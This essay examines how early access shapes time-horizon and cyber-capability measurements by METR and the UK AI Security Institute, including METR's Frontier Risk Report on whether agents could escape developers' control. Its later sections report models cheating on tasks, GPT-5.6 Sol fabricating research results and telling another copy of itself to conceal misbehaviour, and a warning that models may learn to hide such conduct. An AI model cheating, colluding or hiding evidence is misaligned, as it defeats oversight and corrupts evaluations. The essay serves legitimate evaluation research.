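METR also has to divide its researchers' time between time horizons and other work. Its *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November 2025 describes work on assessing the risk of losing control of AI, measuring capabilities, and developing ways to monitor AI systems. According to Mother Jones, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026, or 44 researcher-weeks. If measuring one time horizon took two people two weeks, the same effort could have produced 11 measurements, although the public would have learned nothing from them about Anthropic's unreleased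 models.

More early access would not necessarily lead to more time-horizon measurements, because METR may use the access to answer other questions. In September 2026, METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before release, under an unpaid agreement. It published a summary on release day after giving Anthropic the opportunity to review and edit the text. METR chose five tests related to AI research, including a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. It wanted to assess whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. These questions matter more directly for the risk METR worries about than another time-horizon measurement, so this was probably a sensible use of the ten days.

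OpenAI's early-access models had a lag of about zero, while the models in the table had a median lag of 25 days. Early access may not account for all of this difference, because developers and METR did not assign it at random. A developer may offer early access to models it considers important, and METR may prioritize the same models because of their possible risks, so it might have measured them quickly even without early access.

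Comparing models from a single developer doesn't isolate the cause of the lag either. The measurement lag for OpenAI's models rose from zero for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 to 55 days for GPT-5.2, released 22 days later. METR was preparing its new task suite at that time, and the terms of access may also have changed. The log doesn't show how much each contributed to the longer lag.

METR could make the comparison much more informative by publishing the dates when it received access to each model, began the main runs and finished checking the results. Readers could then see how long each model was in the queue and how long the work took. Measuring how many days early access itself saves would require developers to grant it for reasons unrelated to the models, for example by drawing lots among routine releases.

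## Claude Mythos Preview and the four-company exercise of early 2026

Anthropic gave METR access to Claude Mythos Preview before announcing the model, but METR's time horizon for it came out a month after the announcement. In the same weeks, METR was testing the best internal models of four companies for its first Frontier Risk Report, an assessment of whether AI agents inside those companies could escape their developers' control. The two calendars overlap:

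| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 February | METR's assessment window for the four companies opens |
| 24 February | Anthropic makes an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff |
| March | METR tests an early version of Mythos Preview |
| 16 March | The four-company window closes |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| 8 May | METR publishes the model's time horizon |
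| 19 May | METR publishes the Frontier Risk Report |

### The March window

Anthropic expected Mythos Preview to be very capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company for the first time held a 24-hour safety review before letting its staff use an early version widely. It then used the model internally for six weeks before announcing it, and offered it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

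METR tested the model during "a limited time window", according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Anthropic confirms that METR and Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, both tested it before release. Anthropic doesn't explain why METR's window was limited, nor does METR on its results page. Security is one plausible reason, since the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems. Another is that the four-company exercise closed on 16 March.

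METR lists the model as "Claude Mythos Preview (early)" but doesn't identify the checkpoint. It may have been the version that Anthropic's staff received on 24 February or a somewhat later one. Most of the results in Anthropic's system card come from the final version, which isn't quite the same model that METR measured. Anthropic says some of its most effective training against reckless behaviour came after the early versions, but it doesn't say how much the model's abilities changed in that time.

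A short testing window can lower a model's results. Other outside testers, whom Anthropic does not name, gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week for the same work. Anthropic called the model "severely time constrained" in these tests and gave lack of time as one reason it missed the fifth insight.

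METR could run into the same problem as models improve. An agent needs much more time for a task that takes a person 30 hours than for one that takes a person 30 minutes. If the access window stays the same length, METR will have less time to repeat runs that fail for technical reasons.

Early access did not lead to early publication in this case. METR published the model's time horizon 31 days after the announcement, compared with a median lag of 25 days for the models it measured outside OpenAI's 2025 early-access arrangements. At least 38 days passed between the end of the March testing and publication. METR's rule that a model must be public explains the wait only until 7 April.

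METR's other work probably explains part of the remaining wait. METR added GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to its results in mid-April and was also preparing the four-company report. On 8 May, the day it added Mythos Preview, it published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, according to METR's *Featured Research*. METR may also have needed time to decide how to present a result at the limit of what its tasks could measure.

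METR normally plots a model at the date of its first public announcement, which for Mythos Preview is 7 April. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version for 42 days by then. Plotting only this model at the date internal use began would make progress look faster than it was, because Anthropic had presumably also used Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it.

### What "at least 16 hours" means

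METR estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval extends below 16 hours, so the true value could be lower. METR does not give precise estimates above 16 hours, so "at least" presumably means that its point estimate was above that limit.

Only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. The evidence for how long people take on long tasks is also weak. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the other 26.

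This problem began before Mythos Preview. The upper bound of Opus 4.6's confidence interval, 66 hours, was about 13 times the lower bound, while for Mythos Preview the ratio was between six and seven. Someone who appears to work at METR wrote in a reply to the LessWrong post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat* that METR could not accurately measure Opus 4.6's real horizon.

As with Opus 4.6, longer access would not have made the estimate much more precise, because the suite would still have had too few long tasks.

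According to The Decoder, METR said the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best publicly known ones, but could not be used to compare them precisely or to extrapolate from the result. It was therefore unsuitable for detecting acceleration, which requires precise comparisons.

The result of at least 16 hours is close to what growth at the existing pace would have produced. The previous record was 12 hours, for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released 61 days before it announced Mythos Preview. In 61 days, the horizon would have grown to about 17 hours with a doubling time of four months, or about 15 hours with the older doubling time of seven months. But 16 hours is only a lower bound, so the improvement could have been much larger.

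### Was it a jump?

Many people had concluded that Mythos Preview was a jump before METR published anything. On the day of the announcement, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* estimated its horizon from SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. He converted Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% to a horizon of 34.4 hours and Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% to 6 hours, and called the difference a "huge discontinuous jump". He warned that nobody knew the highest score a model could reach on this test, so the horizons "could really be anything". His estimate for Opus 4.6 was also only half the horizon that METR measured.

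Anthropic provided more substantial evidence. It combined results from hundreds of mostly internal tests into its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, then fitted one straight line to its best models' scores before a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it. With three breakpoints, the second line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the first. The 4.3 figure comes from placing the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, so it depends on a single new model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic also cautioned that few of its tests were hard enough to place this model precisely on the index.

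Anthropic attributed the improvement to human research because the people responsible for it said they had received little help from AI. It did not publish the details, but shared more of them with outside reviewers.

Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used the highest of Anthropic's ratios, 4.28 times the old pace. At that rate, the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would equal about 8.6 months of ordinary progress. With a doubling time of three months, this is 2.86 doublings, which would raise the horizon from 12 hours to 87. The article also argued that a horizon above 40 hours was likely because Mythos Preview had passed Anthropic's 40-hour threshold on two of three research tasks.

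That second argument is weak. Opus 4.6 had also passed the 40-hour threshold on the task of speeding up code for AI chips when Anthropic used an experimental scaffold, yet METR measured its horizon at 12 hours. Models can be unusually good at optimization tasks, where they can try many small changes and immediately see which ones help.

Todd was more cautious in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written before METR's result. From the past relation between Anthropic's index and METR's horizons, he expected Mythos Preview to have a time horizon of about 40 hours at 50% success and six hours at 80%. He considered this about six months of progress in two. But he thought the most plausible explanations were chance, Anthropic catching up with its competitors, or an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not keep repeating.

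METR's interval allows a rough check on these estimates:

| Basis of the estimate | 50% horizon | Within METR's interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-month doubling time from Opus 4.6 | 15 hours | yes |
| Four-month doubling time from Opus 4.6 | 17 hours | yes |
| SWE-bench Verified score | 34 hours | yes |
| Anthropic's index and its past relation to horizons | 40 hours | yes |
| Anthropic's index at its steepest slope | 87 hours | no |

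So METR's result is evidence against the most extreme estimate, at least for the early version, but it doesn't distinguish between steady progress and a large jump.

Some people on social media panicked when METR published its graph. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the headline number requires only 50% success and that the tasks cover only software. Both points are good reasons not to conclude that Mythos Preview could replace engineers. But METR uses the same 50% threshold and mostly software tasks for every model, so neither point explains why the trend in time horizons would steepen.

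Marcus's stronger argument was that Mythos Preview was close to trend on the broader Epoch index. He relied on a graph by Ramez Naam because Epoch had not published an official score. Forecasting AI Futures suspected errors in the graph because at least one older model's score did not match Epoch's published number. A commenter on Todd's article explained that Naam had converted Anthropic's own scores to Epoch's scale, so the graph was not independent evidence against the jump Anthropic reported.

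The two graphs can both be right. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview only with its own earlier models, while Naam also included models from OpenAI and Google. If Anthropic had been behind on this index, catching up would look like a jump for the company but not for the industry. The industry comparison is the better guide to whether AI as a whole is speeding up.

Some later evidence pointed against a lasting change of pace. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back in line with Anthropic's earlier trend. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure, which is consistent with either a steady fast pace or an accelerating one.

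Todd had suggested a better test, the 80% horizon. He predicted it would be six hours, a range where METR has plenty of tasks, since 197 of the 228 take less than eight hours. Marcus also noted that the suite had room left at 80%, and said the 80% graph had the same general shape at a much lower level. When a model gets too close to the top of the suite, METR could report the 80% horizon first and give the 50% horizon only as a lower bound.

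### What the four companies agreed to

METR had been planning the four-company exercise since at least the previous autumn. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) proposed assessing each AI company as a whole at regular intervals, instead of one model at a time, and combining the results into a public report on the industry.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first round. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each of them provided:

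- access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning traces;
- non-public information about the capabilities of these models;
- non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI internally;
- information about trends in its pace of progress.

A METR researcher also worked inside Anthropic for three weeks to test its internal monitoring, a separate project that an Anthropic employee had initiated.

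METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, says the public report is over 300 pages long. The companies received a draft for information only, one week before the planned publication date. METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

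The companies did not have the right to approve the public report. METR therefore had more independence than under its 2025 agreement with OpenAI, which required OpenAI to approve the text. METR said in its launch announcement, collected in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, that the companies had "no editorial control". That is true of METR's wording and conclusions, but the companies still decided how much of the underlying evidence readers could see.

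The companies could remove or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a removal only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that it did not note the removal of some interesting supporting details. It said that, apart from the exceptions marked in the report, no company had removed anything important to METR's conclusions.

This statement is less reassuring for someone interested in whether AI progress is accelerating. METR's main conclusion was about whether AI agents could operate inside a company without permission. A figure showing that one company's models were improving twice as fast as before might barely have changed that conclusion. METR could therefore have left it out without a note, even if it was the most important figure in the report for judging the pace of progress.

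Before first approving a disclosure, a company could also leave without METR telling anyone. The four named companies stayed to the end, but readers presumably would not know if a fifth had started and left because it disliked the results. METR also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies' capabilities, and dropped some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its assessment.

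A reader commenting on METR's summary argued that METR needs the companies more than they need METR. This is probably true, since no company had to take part. The silent exit may have been necessary to get all four to join an untried procedure. It would be harder to justify in later rounds, when companies know what to expect. METR wants clearer standards in future for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

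The public report appeared 64 days after the assessment window closed. METR had to test models from four companies, write four private reports and wait for the companies' decisions on disclosure. Its summary gives no dates for these steps, so it doesn't show how much of the 64 days was due to the companies. The final notice period took only about a week.

### Was Mythos Preview part of the exercise?

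The model Anthropic provided for the four-company exercise was probably Claude Mythos Preview, but METR has not confirmed this. Anthropic had agreed to provide its most capable internal model at the time of the assessment, and from 24 February that was almost certainly Mythos Preview. The exercise's window was open until 16 March, and METR tested Mythos Preview sometime that month.

*Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, notes that METR does not say whether it tested Mythos Preview for the report. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality and rules that cover relationships with AI companies as well as access to models, so METR's silence is not evidence that it did or did not test the model.

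Alternatively, Anthropic may have decided which model to provide when the window opened on 16 February, eight days before its staff received Mythos Preview. Or METR may have tested Mythos Preview in a separate evaluation in the second half of March, before the announcement.

If the measurement was part of the exercise, METR had at most 16 days in March for it. That is about the same as the 15 days it spent on o3, and enough for a normal measurement if nothing went badly wrong. The end of the exercise would then explain why the window was limited.

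### Which capability results became public

Mythos Preview was still internal during the four-company window. METR published its time horizon 11 days before the Frontier Risk Report, after Anthropic had announced the model. In the report's summary, METR doesn't name the internal models or give their time horizons.

METR did publish general findings, based on six sets of tests, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement.

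According to 80,000 Hours, the best models METR examined completed almost all of its software engineering tasks, including some that would take a professional 10 or 20 hours. If the internal models did that well, the missing time horizons matter less, because METR could probably have given only a lower bound for the best of them, as it did for Mythos Preview.

Cheating also made results on the hardest tasks difficult to interpret. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. METR would have had to check such runs carefully before counting any as successes.

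The private reports presumably contain more detailed results for each company. METR's summary does not show which company had the strongest model, how far that company's internal models were ahead of its released ones, or whether the four companies were improving at the same pace. Which company had the strongest model is commercially sensitive, and the companies have a fair reason to keep it from their competitors. But the public could learn about the overall pace without knowing which company was ahead.

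After each round, METR could publish the longest time horizon among the internal models it tested, without naming the model or company. The agreements already allow companies to remain anonymous, so METR would need only their consent to disclose the number. The number would cover models that developers never release, and its date would depend on METR's schedule instead of a product launch. Competitors might still guess which company developed the model. METR would need a few rounds to show a trend, and it has only tentative plans for a second one, in late 2026.

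## The UK AI Security Institute's series on cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation within Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, publishes a second series of time horizons, measured on hacking tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that these time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and in May it reported that two new models had clearly exceeded both trends. One might expect developers to give a government evaluator earlier or better access than they give a nonprofit, so the series also shows how much such access could help.

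### How the measure differs from METR's

The tasks ask a model to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained computer system. They test skills such as reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. The institute borrowed METR's method, but made different choices about almost everything that goes into it, as it explained in May 2026 in the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

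| | AI Security Institute | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the tasks | finding and exploiting security weaknesses | mostly software engineering |
| Main success rate | 80% | 50% |
| Token limit per attempt | 2.5 million | up to 32 million (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 6 | 31 |

The institute gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on the cyber tasks and a 50% horizon of 1 hour 53 minutes in METR's measurements. The tasks, success rates and token limits differ, so the two figures don't conflict, and only the doubling times are worth comparing.

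The institute keeps the token limit low and the scaffold simple so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a horizon. Under the limit, a model that does the same work with fewer tokens gets a longer horizon, even if it can't do anything new. But the institute also found that recent models gain more than older ones from a higher limit, so the low limit probably hides part of their improvement.

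Experts were timed on over a third of the tasks, and the institute relied on expert estimates for the rest. It has few measured times for the six longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models. METR's suite has the same weakness.

### From eight months to 4.7

| Date of estimate | Result | Models behind it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | doubling every 8 months | unnamed, released up to October 2025 | in the institute's first trends report |
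| February 2026 | doubling every 4.7 months | unnamed | a rounded figure on 15 April, details in mid-May |
| May 2026 | both trends exceeded, no new doubling time | Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | mid-May |

The eight-month figure comes from the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute reported that the length of cyber tasks models could complete 50% of the time grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. It called the figure an estimated upper bound, so the true pace could have been faster, and later said the figure was the same at an 80% success rate. It did not name the models or say which of them it had tested before launch, but the newest were at most about two months old when it made the estimate.

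In February 2026 the institute estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering first appeared. It has not said which new models prompted this revision either. Leaving out any one model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the revision does not depend on any single model.

The two estimates cover different periods, so the pace may not have nearly doubled over one winter, as they seem to show. The chart behind the eight-month figure goes back to early 2023, while the 4.7-month figure covers only the period since late 2024. If progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, leaving out the slower early years would shorten the doubling time even if nothing had changed between November and February. The start date made a large difference in another cyber series, by the AI safety firm Lyptus Research, which tested models with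 the help of ten security professionals. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

So the acceleration may be real but have begun earlier than the revision suggests. METR had already reported in March 2025 a doubling time of about four months for the 2024 models alone. The institute could clear this up by recalculating its November estimate using only data from late 2024 onwards.

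The February estimate also took a while to reach the public. According to Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*, British ministers wrote to businesses on 15 April that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling roughly every four months instead of every eight. That was 46 to 73 days after the institute made its estimate, depending on the day in February. The ministers may have had a newer estimate, since 4.7 months rounds to five. The institute's own explanation came about a month later, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) covered it on 14 May.

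Earlier access to models would not have shortened this wait, because the institute already had its result. The institute says it tracks the pace of progress to help governments prepare, so it may have told the government first. That is a reasonable priority for a government body, but it means that an earlier measurement won't necessarily be published earlier.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

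The institute tested Mythos Preview before deployment and published its first findings in April. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that the model was the first AI system to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company. The simulation is a cyber range, a small network of computers that a model must break into from one end to the other. The institute thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The ministers' letter of 15 April also drew on the tests, so the main finding was public within eight days of Anthropic's announcement.

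The institute then received a newer checkpoint, which completed the attack in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten for the first version, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. With so few attempts, chance could explain that difference. But the newer checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. The institute concluded that testing a later version of the same model can noticeably change the institute's estimates. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview could also change, since the only point for the model on METR's plot comes from an early version.

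The institute published its results for GPT-5.5 on 30 April. Digital Today reported that the model succeeded 71.4% of the time on the institute's hardest set of individual tasks, slightly more than Mythos Preview's 68.6%. GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to solve one reverse-engineering task that might take an expert 12 hours. In its May post, the institute describes the tests of Mythos Preview as pre-deployment but does not say when it first had access to GPT-5.5.

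The institute published time horizons for both models in mid-May, about five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and two weeks after the GPT-5.5 results. METR had published its horizon for Mythos Preview a few days earlier, but still had none for GPT-5.5 in September.

By a rough calculation, Mythos Preview was far above the trend. Anthropic announced it 190 days after releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. If Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes lay on the trend line, a doubling time of 4.7 months would predict an 80% horizon of about 40 minutes for Mythos Preview. Instead, the model completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once the institute removed the token limit. Sonnet 4.5 may have been somewhat below the line, but that would hardly explain such a large gap.

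The size of the jump is unknown, though, because the longest task takes 12 hours and a model that never fails the long tasks gives no evidence of where its success would start to fall. A set of only six tasks could also happen to be unusually easy for AI. The institute therefore gave no new doubling time and said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a faster trend.

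The institute's comparison with METR's data suggests that the jump was mainly in hacking. Using METR's 80% horizons, the institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024 without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it. A single model has a limited effect on a fitted trend, but a jump as big as the one on the cyber tasks should have shortened the doubling time much more, and METR's tasks were still hard enough to measure such a jump at 80% success. I therefore wouldn't treat the institute's result as evidence that AI progress in general suddenly sped up.

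### Since May 2026

The institute's main later results come from cyber ranges instead of time horizons. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results on a harder range, Zero Energy. The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, and the institute did not deliberately plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

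The institute spent five months building the Zero Energy range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it, and a median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The institute was surprised despite having access to unreleased models. Even at February's pace, time horizons would have slightly more than doubled while it was building the range.

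The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute as seeing "no evidence to suggest that this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down". This is stronger than its May statement, and the new models make an isolated break less likely. But a cyber range measures acceleration poorly, because a model must get through a long chain of steps to complete an attack, and a small improvement at each step can turn almost certain failure into frequent success.

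If a model had the same independent chance of passing each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, it would complete the whole attack about 3% of the time at 90% per step, and 52% of the time at 98% per step. A steady rise in the chance per step could therefore look like a sudden leap to someone who sees only complete attacks. The institute does not use its ranges to calculate time horizons because, it said, there are too few of them.

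Zero Energy also had flaws as a test of real attacks. It had no defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* notes. The institute still considers its findings a lower bound on what the models can do.

### The basis of access

The institute depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, since no British law requires them to hand over an unreleased model. It works partly through agreements with individual companies, such as a memorandum of understanding on research with Google DeepMind, which the institute described as deepening their partnership. Such memoranda are usually statements of intent rather than enforceable contracts.

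The institute's published results show some of the access developers provide. Anthropic supplied Mythos Preview before deployment and a newer checkpoint later. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that, for Zero Energy, the institute tested models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The institute also has the resources for long runs, since it allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges.

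The institute publishes scores for named models, including comparisons between Anthropic's and OpenAI's. It keeps the details of dangerous tasks secret to prevent misuse. Its May post does not mention whether the two companies reviewed the text or could remove anything from it. METR's reports state such terms, which helps readers judge METR's independence. The institute could add a similar note to each result without revealing anything sensitive.

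The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. These agreements, also voluntary, provided for access to major new models before and after release. The UK institute compared its doubling time with METR's figures, not CAISI's.

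### Does a government evaluator get earlier or better access?

The UK government presented the trends report in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, saying that the institute allowed it to understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact". Both the institute and METR get models before launch. Mythos Preview is the one model that allows a direct comparison, and both tested it before the announcement. The institute published useful findings much sooner, but METR was slightly faster to publish a time horizon.

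The December results don't show a timing advantage either. OpenAI said the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra had come out two weeks earlier, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI solved the hardest cyber task in five hours and for $50*. The median run took 15 hours, so the institute could have done all 12 runs after the release if it ran several at once.

The disabled safeguards are a clearer advantage. OpenAI restricts the cyber functions of the public version and grants access to them only after a separate check. An ordinary customer who ran the institute's tasks on the public model might therefore measure its refusals as well as its ability. If a developer refuses to cooperate, METR can use the public model instead. The institute would find that much harder, so it needs developers' help even after a model is on sale.

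For judging acceleration, though, the internal information that METR received in the four-company exercise is probably worth more than another set of hacking results.

Being a government body also doesn't guarantee that the institute can test every company's models at the same time. In December it tested only OpenAI's models, and it said it expected to test other companies' models. Until it does, it can show that OpenAI's newest models are much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, but not whether the industry's best models have improved faster than before.

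## GPT-5.6 Sol and the new tasks of November 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR early and thorough access to its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR could not determine the model's time horizon. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR endorsed none of these numbers. It published its next time-horizon plot on 20 November, with a new set of longer and more open-ended tasks.

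### What OpenAI supplied

METR had the model before launch, as R&D World reported, and published its findings on 26 June, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). METR lists what OpenAI provided:

- the final checkpoint, and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards;
- the model's raw chain of thought, the unedited text of its reasoning;
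- a guide for outside assessors to setting up OpenAI's Codex scaffold;
- updated answers to the main claims in the questionnaire from METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report.

OpenAI also shared other benchmark scores and described incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company.

These materials addressed most of the weaknesses of the 2025 evaluations. This time METR had the final checkpoint, and the setup guide should make it quicker to compare METR's scaffold with Codex. METR could use the railfree version to check whether the model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because a safeguard stopped it.

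As in 2025, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the right to approve the text. OpenAI approved a report that its flagship model cheated more than any public model METR had tested in the same way. This is some evidence that OpenAI's review really was limited to confidential material.

### Three estimates from the same runs

In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by finding information about the expected answers that METR had meant to hide. METR measured the rate of cheating in its ReAct scaffold, a simple loop in which the model reasons, uses a tool and reads the result. In its system card, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results."

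METR calculated the horizon in three ways. The last column shows the doubling time each result would imply since Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours and came out 141 days before METR's report.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | none, since the horizon fell slightly |
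| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 55 days |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not stated | 31 days or less |

A reader could therefore conclude that progress had stopped or become several times faster. Steady growth with a four-month doubling time would have produced a horizon of about 27 hours, which is inside both of METR's intervals. The upper end of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is nearly six years of full-time human work.

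The estimates are so far apart because the longest tasks strongly influence the fitted curve and METR has few of them. Its suite has only five tasks of 16 hours or more, and six runs of each make 30 runs. Suppose the model's 80% horizon is one fifth of its 50% horizon, which is within the range that Kwa and colleagues found for earlier models. A 50% horizon of 11.3 hours then means a success rate of about 43% on a 16-hour task, or roughly 13 successes in 30 runs. A horizon of 71 hours means a rate of 78%, or roughly 23 successes, and a horizon of 270 hours means 92%, or roughly 28. About five runs would then separate a horizon of 71 hours from one of 270. METR's real calculation uses all the tasks and re-estimates the steepness of the curve, so these numbers only illustrate the problem.

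Each way of treating the cheating has a flaw. METR normally counts it as failure, which keeps new results comparable with old ones. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so its measured time horizon may be too short.

Counting detected cheating as success is harder to defend. Someone who finds the answer to a ten-hour problem in a few minutes has not done ten hours of work. Finding an exploit also takes skill, but the time humans need for the task measures the difficulty of the intended solution, not the exploit.

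When METR discarded the runs in which the model cheated, it had no data left for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Discarding runs would work if the model cheated equally often on easy and hard tasks.

Imprecision alone does not explain why METR rejected the 11.3-hour estimate. The top of its confidence interval is eight times the bottom, compared with about 13 times for Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR had published as a normal result. A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the tasks and runs, but not for the choice of scoring rule, which can change this result by a factor of 24. Scoring GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's cheating as failure had changed that model's horizon by a factor of only about 1.4.

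The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* called the performance numbers barely usable. METR published all three numbers with its reasons for doubting them. This was more useful than leaving the model out, as METR did with GPT-5.5, because readers could see what had gone wrong.

### METR's judgement without a number

METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models in software and research. It therefore did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based these judgments on the other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

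This is reasonable for assessing immediate danger. A model would have to be far above the trend to automate AI research, and such a large jump would probably have shown up in the other benchmarks. But METR partly assumed that the trend had continued, so its judgement can't be used as evidence of whether the trend continued or accelerated. The other benchmark scores came from OpenAI.

More time with the model might have helped, because METR could have repaired the exploitable tasks, stated the rules more clearly and run the tasks again. METR believes that a scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. These changes would have been easier if METR had seen the same behaviour in an earlier checkpoint. METR's report doesn't give the dates of its access, so readers can't tell how much of this work it could have done before the launch.

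If METR had changed the instructions for only one model, that model's result would no longer have been comparable with the others in the series. METR would have had to rerun at least the strongest earlier models with the new instructions, which it could have done without OpenAI's help as long as those models were still on sale.

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had found and reported the model's bad behaviour, including its cheating, had not trained against its chain of thought, and had monitored its use inside the company. METR thought the same practices would probably also reveal more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. However, the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR warned that if future models seemed to behave much better, they might only have learned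 to hide their bad behaviour, and that an ordinary test before launch could not rule this out.

Hidden cheating would be a serious problem for measuring acceleration, because a new model that hid its cheating better than the last one would appear more capable even if it wasn't. Access to a model's raw reasoning is one of the few ways to expose hidden cheating.

### From 8 May to 20 November

METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its log on 8 May. The log still ended there in mid-August and on 2 September, when METR still called Time Horizon 1.1 its current suite. Press reports on the November plot mention no new measurement in between. The gap was therefore 196 days. The longest earlier gap between new models in the log was 72 days, from April to June 2025.

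People who relied on METR's data had nothing new to plot. In *The Task Horizon*, Poleg keeps a chart based on METR's results file and expects to update it monthly. At the beginning of September, the chart's latest observation was from April, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Other numbers appeared during the gap, but none could extend the series. The three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were on the usual scale but not reliable. METR's expenditure horizon measures money instead of time, and The Decoder reported values between zero and $3,300 for the six models METR tested.

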